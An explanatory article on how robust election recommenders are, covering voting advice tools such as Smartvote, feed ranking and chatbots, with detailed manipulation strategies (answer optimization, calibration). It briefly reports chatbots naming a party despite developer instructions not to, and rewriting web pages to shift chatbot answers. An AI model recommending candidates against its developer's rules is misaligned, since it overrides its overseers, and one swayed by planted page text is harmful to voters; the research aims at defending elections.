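# Robustness of recommender systems that influence elections, and how their resilience is measured

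## Which recommenders do voters use, and how do they work?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a particular person, such as products or films, from more than anyone could look through. Voters encounter recommenders in online questionnaires that rank parties or candidates based on their answers, in social media feeds where an algorithm orders political posts, and, more recently, in AI chatbots that they ask whom to vote for. A candidate who ranks higher in any of these reaches more voters at almost no cost, so candidates, parties and outsiders all have a motive to interfere. A recommender is robust if its recommendations stay reliable despite such interference.

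The questionnaire tools are the easiest of the three to examine because their operators usually publish the formula. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ETH Zurich, uses the published formula and data from the Swiss tool Smartvote to measure how much different people could change its recommendations. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from this paper.

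### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application is an online tool that ranks parties or candidates by how closely their answers to policy questions match a voter's. StemWijzer, the best-known Dutch tool, began before the web, in 1989, as a booklet with 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the Dutch civic-education body that makes the tool. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a census had found at least one such tool in more than 80 countries by September 2025.

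Smartvote, run by the non-profit association Politools, requires the most effort from its users. Its full questionnaire for the 2023 national election had 75 questions, and a short version had 30. Most questions concern a specific policy, such as raising the retirement age, and offer four answers: yes, rather yes, rather no, no. A few use a seven-step scale to ask about general values, and a few use a five-step scale to ask whether the state should spend more or less on something. Candidates must answer all the same questions themselves. Voters can skip any question and mark others as important or unimportant. The result page ranks individual candidates, each with a percentage, and separately ranks lists. It ranks both because Swiss voters may cast a party's ready-made list or put together their own from individual candidates.

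The German Wahl-O-Mat is simpler. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, it presents 38 statements, and users answer each with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". StemWijzer has 30 statements and three similar answer options, and both tools rank only parties.

### From answers to a ranking

The matching method is the formula that turns two sets of answers into a distance or a similarity score. It starts by coding answers as numbers. On Smartvote's policy questions, "yes" is 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. A complete set of answers becomes a list of 75 numbers, one per question, called the answer vector. The voter also has a list of weights, with 2 for an important question, 1 for a normal one and 0.5 for an unimportant one. A skipped question has weight 0 and is left out of the calculation.

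Write *v* for the voter's answer to a question, *c* for the candidate's and *w* for the weight, and let Σ stand for the sum over all questions. Three matching methods cover the tools described above. The L1 distance, or city-block distance, adds up the differences:

L1 = Σ *w* · |*v* − *c*|

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance of school geometry. It squares each weighted difference before adding, and takes the square root at the end:

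L2 = √( Σ (*w* · (*v* − *c*))² )

Agreement count adds up the weights of the questions on which the voter and candidate gave exactly the same answer, and a higher total means a better match. It ignores how far apart their answers are on the other questions.

These three methods would rank most pairs of candidates in the same order, but they can also give opposite orders. Suppose a voter answers three questions with (100, 0, 100) and weights them equally. Candidate A answers (100, 100, 100), agreeing fully on the first and third questions and disagreeing totally on the second. Candidate B answers (75, 25, 25), which is mildly on the voter's side for the first two questions and mildly on the other side for the third.

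| Method | Candidate A | Candidate B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0 + 100 + 0 = 100 | 25 + 25 + 75 = 125 | A |
| L2 distance | √10,000 = 100 | √6,875 ≈ 83 | B |
| Agreement count | 2 identical answers | 0 identical answers | A |

The difference arises because L2 squares each gap. A gap of 100 adds 10,000 to the sum, while a gap of 25 adds only 625, so A's single total disagreement outweighs all of B's smaller ones together. A candidate who avoids the ends of the scale never has a gap of 100 with any voter. Whether A or B represents this voter better is a political judgement.

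Weights can also reverse the order. If the voter marks the second question as important, A's L1 distance doubles to 200 while B's rises only to 150, so B now wins under L1 as well. Under L2, the weight is squared along with the difference, so a weight of 2 multiplies a question's contribution to the sum by four.

Voters see a percentage, so the tool needs one more step. Smartvote divides the distance by the largest distance possible with that voter's weights, and subtracts the result from one:

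similarity = 100 · (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

In the three-question example, with equal weights, the largest possible L1 distance is 300 and the largest L2 distance is about 173. Candidate A therefore scores 67% under L1 and 42% under L2, and candidate B scores 58% and 52%. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable, which matters because Smartvote has changed its method. According to its *Voting recommendation* page, the tool used the straight-line distance (L2) until 2025 and now uses the city-block distance (L1). Berdoz and colleagues analysed data from the earlier period, so "Smartvote's method" in their results means L2.

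Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) sets out the current rules with a worked example. A voter answers "yes" to four questions, and a candidate answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. Under the old formula, the same answers would have produced a 36% match.

Wahl-O-Mat, published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), calculates each party's percentage match with a user by counting points. In the scoring grid of the bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), a party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one if only one of them is neutral, and none for the opposite answer. A party with 44 of 78 possible points is shown as a 56.4% match. This is equivalent to using the L1 distance, because if the three answers are coded as 0, 50 and 100, a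 party loses one point for each step between its answer and the user's. The bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives double weight to statements the user marked as important and excludes skipped ones.

StemWijzer uses agreement count. In its municipal version, ProDemos gives a point only for an exact match and counts a statement given extra weight as two statements. The two tools therefore score neutral answers differently. If a voter agrees with a statement on which a party is neutral, the party gets half credit in Germany and none in the Netherlands. Other tools have used less common formulas. In 2014, EUVox averaged the L1 distance with a second measure based mainly on whether the voter and party lean the same way on a question.

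### Visibility and the Smartvote data

Checking whether a manipulation has worked requires a measure of how much attention a tool gives each candidate. Berdoz and colleagues use visibility, which is how often a candidate or party appears in the top *k* places of the rankings voters see. They define it at three levels.

- For a candidate, *k*-visibility is the share of voters whose top *k* includes that candidate.
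- For a party, it is the share of all top-*k* places that the party's members fill.
- For a list, it is the share of voters for whom the list appears in the top *k* of the list ranking.

For candidates and parties, they set *k* to the number of seats that a canton, a Swiss state, has in the National Council. For lists, they set it to 1, since a voter can cast only one. Both choices match the Smartvote page, which gives prominence to the first three candidates and the first list in Zug, a canton with three seats. If a party's members took two of the top three places for half of Zug's users and none for the rest, the party's visibility would be one third.

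In Zurich, which has 36 seats, 1,029 candidates took part in Smartvote in 2023. If the tool had ranked them at random, each would have appeared in the top 36 for about 3.5% of voters. The most visible real candidate appeared there for almost 25%. This measures how often voters are shown a candidate, not how they vote. Garzia and colleagues report that most studies find some effect on party choice or turnout, though its size varies considerably with the study design.

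Politools gave the ETH team its records from the 2019 and 2023 elections. After cleaning, the 2023 dataset has 4,983 candidates on 623 lists and 485,838 voters, and the 2019 dataset has 3,926 candidates and 389,881 voters. About 85% of all candidates filled in the questionnaire in each election, so the candidate data is nearly complete. The raw 2023 file had 1,662,683 recommendations, more than three for each voter who remained after cleaning. The team kept one recommendation per voter and removed questionnaires that had fewer than 15 answers, had more than 14 identical answers in a row, or were completed before the launch or after election day.

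Smartvote users are younger, more urban and further left than the Swiss electorate, and cleaning the data cannot correct this. The right-wing Swiss People's Party won 27.9% of the vote in 2023, but only 9.8% of the Smartvote users who named a preferred party chose it. The Social Democrats won 18.2% of the vote and were preferred by 27.6% of those users. Visibility figures from these data are accurate about what Smartvote users saw, but they cannot be generalized to all Swiss voters, especially for parties whose supporters rarely use the tool.

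### Engagement-ranked feeds

A social media feed starts from behaviour. The platform keeps a record of what each user has watched, liked, shared, answered and scrolled past, and of the accounts that the user follows. When someone opens the app, the software collects a pool of possible posts, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to react to each of them in various ways. A typical ranking formula multiplies each of these probabilities by a value that the platform has chosen for that reaction, then adds up the products:

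score = Σ (value of a reaction · probability that this user reacts in that way)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, usually after further rules have removed banned material and broken up runs of similar posts. The user sees a stream of posts without percentages or a ranking of parties. The system ranks a candidate's video against football clips and friends' holiday pictures.

That formula does not require a party's position on issues such as taxes, or a voter's opinion on them. A feed recommends a party only indirectly, when posts by or about it do well, and there is no questionnaire to check the result against to see whether it suits the voter. The platform controls the values and the model, and can change them on any day of a campaign. Because the input is user behaviour, anyone who can open accounts can supply some of it.

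### Chatbots that search the web

Voters can write whatever they like to a chatbot, such as a list of opinions, a worry about rent, or the question of whom to vote for. The large language model behind it produces text by repeatedly predicting a probable continuation, using patterns from its training text. Many chatbots also send queries to a search engine, retrieve some pages, and pass their text to the model with the voter's message. The model then writes an answer, often with links. Researchers call a chatbot or search tool that works this way a generative engine. Without search, a model has no information about what parties promised after its training data ended. Search can fill that gap, but it also allows the content of web pages to affect the advice.

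The chatbot answers in prose. It may describe several parties or name one, and it may first ask about the voter's views. Some companies have tried to keep their chatbots from making recommendations. OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even on request. But Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that the models they tested usually named a party when pressed.

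No step in this process corresponds to the L1 or L2 formula. Atkinson and Saproza note that language models tend to reason about preferences and priorities somewhat like a matching method, but nobody can say with certainty why a given voter got a given party. To judge the advice of Google's Gemini, they had to supply their own formula, which was again the weighted L1 distance. They took German survey respondents' views on three issues (taxes and social spending, immigration, climate) and party positions from an expert survey. They then multiplied each gap between respondent and party by how important the respondent found the issue, and added up the results. Such a formula gives an outside standard for judging a chatbot's advice, whereas Smartvote's ranking can itself be recomputed.

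### How many voters use them

The best figures for voting advice applications come from post-election surveys. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, collected 48 of these surveys from 15 democracies. In the most recent elections, the share of respondents who had used one of these applications ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023, and was more than half in Scandinavia and the Netherlands. Use has grown almost everywhere, but a 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old, and people with a university education are about 20 points more likely to use one than people with only primary schooling.

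Operators' own counts are high, but they are a weaker measure of how many voters use these tools, because some people complete one twice, try several, or are too young to vote. Wahl-O-Mat recorded 26 million uses for the 2025 federal election, over 22% more than in 2021, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). People completed StemWijzer more than 8 million times before the Dutch election of October 2025, down from 9.1 million in 2023, according to ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). In the 2023 campaign, StemWijzer and one rival together reached 12 million uses, more than the number of votes cast, according to Dutch News (2025). Germany has no recent survey figure to compare with its 26 million, because the national election study dropped the question after 2013.

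The evidence on feeds is vaguer, because most people see political posts without looking for them. The 2025 Dutch national election study found that public broadcasting was still voters' main source of information during the campaign (Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek, *Kernbevindingen rapport 'Veelstemmig'*, 2026). Young people turned to social media more often than others did, but they also often read news sites.

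Only a minority of voters ask a chatbot how to vote. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, reports on a survey of 1,220 people shortly before the October election. In the survey, 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13% said maybe, and 77% thought it unlikely. The likely share was 17.2% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those 55 and over. These figures measure intentions, and the question was broad enough to include people who only wanted an issue explained. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. It reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

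## What does it mean for an election recommender to be robust?

A recommender must respond to its inputs to be useful to voters, so anyone with enough control over those inputs can change its recommendations. A sensible claim of robustness therefore states a limit on how much a particular person can shift the recommendations by making changes of a particular kind and size.

### The parts of a robustness claim

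Anyone who makes such a claim has to settle five things:

- the adversary, who may be a candidate, a party, the tool's operator or an outsider
- what the adversary may change, such as its own answers, a set of accounts or a web page
- the budget, meaning the size of the change, for instance ten answers or a thousand accounts
- the goal, which may be to promote one candidate or to damage another
- the tolerated effect, meaning the largest shift in recommendations that still counts as acceptable.

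Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know a model's structure and settings, from grey-box attackers, who know only which algorithm it uses, and black-box attackers, who know neither. Anyone attacking Smartvote knows the formula from the start, but not the voters' answers.

One general form can hold all of this. Write *x* for everything the system works from (candidates' answers, user records, web pages) and *x′* for the same material after a permitted change. Write E(*t*, *x*) for the exposure of a target *t*, meaning how prominently the recommendations feature that candidate or party. A system is robust at level (*b*, *d*) if

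E(*t*, *x′*) − E(*t*, *x*) ≤ *d*

for every target *t* and every permitted change of size at most *b*. This is a working notation for comparing different studies, and not a published standard. In a voting advice application, exposure is visibility. For chatbots, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) uses an exposure function of a target and an answer, and measures it in three ways.

Suppose ten voters answer a single question, nine with "yes" and one with "no", and the tool shows each voter only the closest candidate. Candidate A has answered "rather yes" and candidate B "no", so B comes first for one voter in ten. If B switches to "yes", B becomes the closest candidate for the other nine, under both the L1 and the L2 distance. This one change raises B's visibility from 10% to 90%, so with these voters the tool is not robust at (one answer, *d*) for any *d* below 80 percentage points. If A had also answered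 "yes", B could only have tied with A by switching. The level of robustness therefore depends on the voters and the rival candidates as well as on the formula.

The output that *d* refers to also matters. On a 75-question questionnaire with equal weights, moving one answer by 25 points changes a candidate's L1 match with any voter by at most a third of a percentage point. The effect on visibility has no such limit, because a candidate just below third place for most voters in Zug could enter the top three for all of those voters by gaining that third of a point.

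Because the definition covers every attack, one successful attack is enough to show that a system is not robust at a given level. Testing cannot show that the system is robust, even if a hundred attacks fail, because a more effective attack may exist. Proving robustness requires a mathematical proof that covers all possible attacks at that level, which is called certified robustness.

As written, the form limits only gains. Cheng and colleagues call an attack that promotes an item a push attack and one that demotes it a nuke attack. The parties' shares of visibility add up to 100%, so whatever one party loses, others gain. If eight parties share all the places and none can gain more than *d*, then none can lose more than 7*d*. This protects the victim only weakly, so anyone worried about nuke attacks should limit the change in both directions.

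### Three adversaries, and no threshold

Berdoz and colleagues propose three robustness properties for voting advice applications, one for each kind of adversary. The first is robustness against candidates and parties, who supply the answers. The second is robustness against platform operators, who choose the matching method, answer options, weights, question order and tie-breaking rule. The third is robustness against question designers, who write the questionnaire. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as Politools does at Smartvote, where it both runs the platform and selects the questions.

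The properties specify an adversary and what it controls, but not a budget *b* or a tolerated effect *d*. Without numbers for both, no tool can pass or fail the properties, and no one can prove that a method satisfies them. The paper instead compares matching methods with each other on a set of metrics. Flanigan and Volić (2026) describe the same three routes of manipulation in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. They list as an open problem the axiomatic study of these tools, in which mathematicians state desirable properties and work out which methods can have them.

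Feeds and chatbots add two more adversaries. The units in the last column of the table below are the obvious ones, but a study could reasonably choose others.

| Adversary | What it controls | Possible unit for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate or party | Its own answers, and how many candidates it fields | Answers changed, candidates added |
| Question writer | The questionnaire | Questions replaced |
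| Platform operator | The formula, weights and display | None that is natural |
| Owner of fake accounts | Some of the behaviour that a feed learns from | Accounts |
| Publisher of web pages | Some of the text that a chatbot retrieves | Pages or passages altered |

### When the adversary runs the system

The operator's row does not fit the form given above, because an operator can leave every input alone and change the system. The comparison then runs between designs. Write E(*t*, *f*) for the exposure of a target under design *f*, with the voters' and candidates' answers held fixed. The condition becomes

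E(*t*, *f′*) − E(*t*, *f*) ≤ *d*

for every design *f′* that the operator may choose. Everything now hangs on "may". An operator with a free hand can write a program that puts one party first for everybody, so no matching method is robust against its own operator. Any limit has to come from outside the formula, for example from a law, an auditor, or a public commitment to a method before the candidates have answered. Distance is a problem as well. Replacing L2 with L1 is one edit to a program, and nobody can say whether that is a bigger change than doubling a weight.

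Organisations with a stake in an election sometimes run the recommender themselves. Kristensen, writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, reported that political parties in Denmark and Sweden had built their own voting advice tools before the European elections, and that one of these tools was among the highest-ranked Danish results on Google. Robustness against manipulation by candidates means little in such a tool, because the party running it has no need to falsify its own answers.

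Question writers have more influence over the rankings than candidates but less than operators. They don't change the formula, but the questions they choose are used to compute every voter's ranking, whereas a candidate can change only their own answers.

### Why the six customary requirements are not enough

Berdoz and colleagues list six properties that people commonly expect of a safe voting advice application:

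- reproducibility: users can obtain the same recommendations again and so check them
- interpretability: people without technical knowledge can follow the reasoning
- transparency: the algorithm and everything else that affects the ranking are open to inspection
- fairness: only positions on issues count, and no other trait of the voter or candidate
- explainability: voters get a clear explanation of their recommendations
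- privacy: voters' answers stay private and anonymous.

The six requirements cover what a tool does with the answers it has, but not whether those answers are honest or whether the formula rewards dishonest ones. A tool could meet all six even if a candidate changed every "yes" to "rather yes" because milder answers gain visibility. It would still give the same ranking for the same answers, use a public formula, base its matches only on issues, and explain each match correctly.

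Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the six properties offer no protection against adversaries. That is right when the adversary is a candidate but slightly too strong when it is the operator. If a tool is transparent and reproducible, outsiders can recompute its rankings and catch a secret change. Fairness, strictly applied, also rules out breaking ties by surname, which Smartvote did. The six properties still allow an operator to publicly adopt a formula that happens to suit one party.

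Two of the requirements, transparency and privacy, can work against robustness. Transparency gives every candidate the formula to optimise against, although secrecy would be worse because it would hide the operator's choices. Privacy makes testing harder. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) audited a Danish tool run by the news outlet Altinget. Altinget keeps no voter answers, so the audit had to simulate voters by adding noise to candidates' answers.

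Existing quality standards give little more help. A 2013 workshop of about 30 political scientists in Lausanne produced the Lausanne Declaration on voting advice applications. As quoted in *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, it asks makers to ensure that the design does not systematically favour a party, and to document the algorithm. Neither rule limits what a dishonest candidate can gain. *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, by Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, describes the declaration as largely outdated and as the only attempt so far at a framework of quality standards.

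The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI mention attacks. In *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024) applied these guidelines to seven voting advice applications, including Smartvote, Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. They identified three attacks specific to this kind of software: tampering with the algorithm, stealing user data, and deceitful answers by parties or candidates. None of the seven operators had published anything about resilience against attacks. Data theft falls outside robustness in the sense used here, because copying data alone doesn't change the recommendations.

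### What robustness is not

Accuracy is how well the advice fits the voter. A tool that showed everyone the same alphabetical list would be perfectly robust against false answers but very inaccurate. Stockinger and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure accuracy. Researchers often count how many users get the party they already preferred, but *A normative set of criteria* points out that users would learn nothing from a tool that always returned the party they expected.

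A recommender is biased if it consistently favours some candidates. An alphabetical list, for example, favours candidates whose names come early in the alphabet, even when nobody manipulates it. Bias is a property of a single set of recommendations, whereas assessing robustness requires comparing two sets. Bias and a lack of robustness often have the same cause. A formula that favours mild answers is biased towards moderates, and it also gives other candidates a motive to pose as moderates.

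Stability under random noise is weaker than robustness because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose 75 answers change slightly, and each change moves a candidate's L1 distance from one voter by 25. The net change is typically around 217 if the directions are random, but 1,875 if an adversary makes them all the same. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment on a standard recommendation model in which both random and adversarial noise reduced performance, and adversarial noise reduced it more.

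In work on voting advice, "robustness" often means stability. Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, tested the Danish newspaper Politiken's tool, which looks up a penalty between 0 and 36 for each pair of answers. They added 1 to one of the penalties for identical answers and gave the tool simulated users who answered at random. Depending on which penalty they changed, 23% to 27% of these users got a different top result, and the party changed for about 8% to 10%. The experiment does not model an attempt to promote a candidate or party. The figures count users whose top result changed, and if as many users switch towards a party as away from it, its exposure stays the same. A tool can therefore be very unstable and still give an adversary little to gain, although instability on this scale is a good reason to check whether an adversary could exploit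 it.

Strategyproofness, a concept from voting theory, means that no participant can gain by misreporting. In the notation above, it resembles robustness with an unlimited *b* and a *d* of zero, but only for a candidate who starts from truthful answers and seeks to promote themselves. Matching by distance is not strategyproof, since B did better in the ten-voter example by adopting the majority's answer. Robustness is more lenient because it tolerates gains up to *d*, and broader because it can cover operators, fake accounts and attacks on rivals. Flanigan and Volić describe a strategyproof method for another democratic process, participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In its idealised version, where the city can fund projects in part, no resident gains by submitting a false budget.

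In the general literature on recommenders, *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) calls a system robust if its performance on test data changes by no more than an accepted amount whenever the change to its training data stays within a set size. This definition has the same two limits as (*b*, *d*), but it measures overall performance, while an election's outcome depends on individual candidates. An attack could put one unknown candidate in 36th place for every voter in Zurich. The other 35 of each voter's top 36 recommendations would stay the same, so average quality would barely change, but the candidate's visibility would rise from 0 to 100%.

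Zhang and colleagues also restrict their definition to training data. This excludes fixed matching formulas, which have no training data, and web pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The definition suits feeds best, which is also where guarantees against a set number of fake accounts, such as the (*e*, *r*) guarantee, apply.

### Why fake voters matter in some systems only

Smartvote ranks candidates for each voter without using data from other voters, so a million fake voter questionnaires would not change which candidates a real voter sees. The fakes could still distort research, because visibility is an average over users. A study that failed to remove them would report a change that no real voter had experienced.

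This protection disappears once a system learns from its users. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each person what similar people liked. Cheng and colleagues note that its strength is also its weakness, because anyone's actions can affect what others see. Stockinger and colleagues mention Choose4Greece, a "social" voting advice tool that bases its advice on how similar users intend to vote. Suppose such a tool recommends whichever party most of a voter's ten nearest neighbours support. Six fake users who gave exactly that voter's answers and all supported the same party would be enough to decide the recommendation.

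Whether a recommender uses machine learning matters less than whether one person's recommendations depend on data that other people supply, and how easily an adversary can supply more of it. Berdoz and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance, a version of L2 that adjusts for how strongly candidates' answers to different questions are correlated. It involves no machine learning, yet when one party's candidates change their answers, the distance between a voter and every other candidate can change too.

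### Hard cases

A candidate who answers "rather yes" may sincerely hold a nuanced view or be open to compromise, as Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge, but a tool receives the same number from that candidate as from one practising answer calibration. The general form ignores motive and limits the effect of both, so a tool can be tested without knowing why candidates answered as they did. However, if an honest change of position can raise a candidate's visibility by 20 points, a dishonest change to the same answers can do so too. A *d* of zero would mean that candidates could never gain by moving closer to the voters. Sometimes a pattern of answers raises suspicion, rather than a single candidate. Stockinger and colleagues report that the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat noticed at least one party whose answers seemed designed to fill an empty corner of its political map, though the evidence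 was only suggestive.

Campaigns also rewrite their websites, which chatbots read. *GEO* (2023) found that changes to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, and that adding quotations, statistics and citations worked well. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) published rewritten product pages for 80 brands on the live web and found that only part of the overall gain survived, and that most gains for individual brands did not. Some edits are useful to voters. If a party adds the cost of its pension plan to its website, answers that draw on the figure are better, and it would be odd to call this an attack. Anyone who claims a chatbot is robust therefore has to specify which edits count. One reasonable approach is to hold the facts constant and measure how much exposure changes with the wording alone. *VoteGEO-Bench* makes a related comparison between rewriting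 with and without a named party to promote, which helps separate the effect of better writing from that of partisan writing.

Genuine surges of support make robustness harder to define. If 1,000 people discover a candidate in the same week and share her videos, a feed may record much the same behaviour as it would from 1,000 fake accounts. A guarantee that limits the influence of any 1,000 accounts therefore also limits a real movement of that size. The platform can do better only with information beyond the behaviour itself, such as evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Even with that evidence, the platform must still decide how to treat real supporters who post on a campaign's instructions. Whether their activity counts as manipulation or ordinary campaigning depends on election rules and can't be determined from the data.

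In the last case, the operator has no neutral setting to depart from. The design condition above compares *f′* with *f*, which assumes that *f* is neutral. L1 and L2 are equally mathematical but favour different candidates, even though Smartvote, according to Stockinger and colleagues, has described its recommendation as purely mathematical and politically neutral. Berdoz and colleagues compare each method's party visibilities with the median under the other methods they tested. This is practical, but the baseline depends on which methods are in the comparison. An alternative without a baseline is to collect all the designs that a fair-minded operator could defend and report the largest difference in a party's exposure between any two of them.

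The tool that Knudsen and colleagues audited shows how much depends on what goes into the collection. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers coded as −2, −1, 1 and 2 because the tool assumes equal steps with a hidden neutral answer in the middle. Altinget left this gap so that two people on opposite sides would always count as further apart than two people on the same side who differ only in strength. That reasoning does not determine the exact distance between "agree" and "strongly agree", which is 1 on this scale. Doubling it gave 37.7% of simulated voters a different top result, the study's headline figure. But doubling it also makes "agree" as far from "strongly agree" as from "disagree", which Altinget wanted to avoid, so Altinget could fairly exclude that setting. Halving the distance is consistent with Altinget's reasoning and still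 changed the top result for 28.2%.

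## How can candidates and parties manipulate a voting advice application?

Candidates supply half of the answers that a voting advice application compares, and parties decide how many candidates to enter. Berdoz and colleagues describe four ways to exploit this. The table shows their highest estimates of the gain in visibility for the 2023 election, when Smartvote still used the L2 distance. A gain of 100% means that visibility doubles.

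| Strategy | What changes | Voter data needed | Highest estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer optimization | One candidate's whole set of answers | Yes | 259% |
| Answer calibration | How strong the answers are | No | 248% |
| Diversification | The number of candidates a party fields | No | 345% |
| List centralization | How alike the candidates on a list answer | No | No estimate |

The percentages have different baselines and come from different kinds of evidence, so they do not show which strategy is the most powerful.

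### Answer optimization

An optimizing candidate chooses all 75 answers on Smartvote's questionnaire to attract voters, regardless of the candidate's own beliefs. The questionnaire allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ different sets of answers, too many for a computer to check one by one, so the ETH team searched for effective sets using simulated annealing, an approximate optimization method.

The program starts with a set of answers, changes it slightly at random, and recalculates the share of voters who would see the candidate in their top *k*. It keeps any change that raises this share, and keeps a change that lowers it with probability exp(−loss/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At a temperature of 1, the program has a 37% chance of keeping a change that loses one percentage point. At 0.2, the chance is below 1%. Accepting some losses early on lets the program move away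 from answers that no small change can improve but that are still far from the best. The method finds good answers but doesn't prove that they are the best, so the true maximum may be higher than the reported figures.

The team added one artificial candidate to the real ones in each canton and tuned its answers to the voters' recorded answers. In Zurich, this candidate reached the top 36 for 53.4% of voters, compared with 24.8% for the most visible real candidate. The artificial candidate's share exceeded 53% in all 26 cantons. The 259% gain in the table comes from Jura, a two-seat canton where the artificial candidate reached 60.1% and the best real one 16.8%. In Zurich, the gain was 116%.

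These gains are for an artificial candidate with no convictions. A real politician who insisted on keeping some positions would have fewer answers to optimize and would probably be less visible than the artificial one.

Candidates also don't have the voters' answers, because voters fill in the questionnaire after the candidates do. The team tested how much this matters by repeating the search with only the first 1% of the voter data.

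| Canton | 1% of its voters | Best real candidate | Artificial candidate, 1% of data | Artificial candidate, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | about 1,050 | 24.8% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| Neuchâtel | about 67 | 46.2% | 32.7% | 70.8% |
| Ticino | about 50 | 29.9% | 25.2% | 58.2% |
| Jura | about 30 | 16.8% | 33.3% | 60.1% |
| Glarus | about 9 | 51.8% | 21.2% | 76.0% |

In Zurich, the small sample was almost as good as the full data. A thousand people is the size of an ordinary opinion poll, so a party could collect such a sample itself if it had the questions early enough and could find people who resemble Smartvote's users. In seven cantons (Neuchâtel, Ticino and five of the six cantons with a single seat), however, the version based on 1% of the data did worse than the best real candidate, probably because the search fits the individual quirks of so few voters. Sample size isn't the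 only factor, since about 30 voters in Jura were enough to achieve twice the visibility of the best real candidate, whose own visibility was low.

In an older experiment, *Mining Democracy*, Etter, Herzen and colleagues (2014) designed a candidate without voter data, using real candidates' answers to the 32 questions of Smartvote's short questionnaire for the 2011 election. They mapped the candidates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which answers differ most and so reduces each candidate's 32 answers to two numbers. They then chose an empty spot near the centre of the map, converted it back into 32 answers, and rounded each to the nearest permitted value. They reasoned that voters are spread more evenly than candidates, so a gap between candidates probably contains voters whom nobody represents well. The resulting candidate appeared in the top 50 for over 100,000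 of about 230,000 voters, roughly twice as often as the best real candidate. A candidate who gave the median answer to every question did not do well.

This attack requires only the rivals' answers, which Smartvote published on its website, but the rivals have to answer first. For the 2023 election, candidates had to finish answering before the tool opened to voters and generally could not change anything afterwards, although 17 were allowed to correct clear errors.

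### Answer calibration

The artificial candidate in Zurich gave an answer at either end of the scale to only 2 of the 75 questions. Its success suggested that mild answers attract recommendations regardless of their content.

Take a voter who answers every question with a plain "yes" or "no", and a candidate who is on the voter's side for a share *p* of the questions. If the candidate also gives only plain answers, an agreement adds nothing to the squared L2 distance and a disagreement adds 100², or 10,000. The average per question is

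strong answers: 10,000 · (1 − *p*)

Now suppose the candidate stays on the same side of every question but switches to "rather yes" and "rather no". An agreement then adds 25², or 625, and a disagreement adds 75², or 5,625. The average becomes

mild answers: 625 · *p* + 5,625 · (1 − *p*)

The second expression is smaller whenever *p* is below 87.5%, so mild answers bring the candidate closer to every such voter who agrees with the candidate on fewer than seven questions in eight. At 70% agreement, the averages are 3,000 and 2,125, and mild answers raise the displayed match from 45% to 54%.

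Under L1, the average distances are 100 · (1 − *p*) for strong answers and 25 · *p* + 75 · (1 − *p*) for mild ones, so mild answers win only when *p* is below 50%. At 70% agreement, switching from strong to mild answers lowers the candidate's match from 70% to 60%. Mild answers still improve a candidate's match with opponents under L1, but they reduce it with supporters.

Real voters also give mild answers, which makes calibration more attractive under both formulas. A voter who answers "rather yes" is closer to a candidate who answers "rather yes" than to one who answers "yes", and closer to one who answers "rather no" than to one who answers "no". If a quarter of the voter's answers are mild, in the same proportion where the voter and candidate agree as where they disagree, the thresholds rise to about 93% under L2 and 67% under L1. If half are mild, calibration wins under both formulas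 at any level of agreement below 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a single question. If all voters answer with a plain yes or no, a plain answer minimizes a candidate's average squared distance only when more than 87.5% of them are on the candidate's side. Few questions are likely to meet that condition, because Smartvote looks for topics on which many candidates disagree, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. This fits the two extreme answers in Zurich. The thresholds explain the direction of the effect but cannot predict its size, because they concern average distance, while visibility depends on being among the few closest candidates.

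To measure the effect, Berdoz and colleagues took one party at a time, made all its candidates' answers mild, left every other party unchanged, and recalculated the rankings. The largest gain in visibility in their overview is 248%, or about three and a half times the original level. They also describe a fourfold increase for some parties, which does not match because it would be a gain of 300%. The average gain across parties, weighted by vote share, was 207% under L2 and 46% under L1. Smartvote's later change to L1 has therefore removed much, but not all, of the reward for mild answers.

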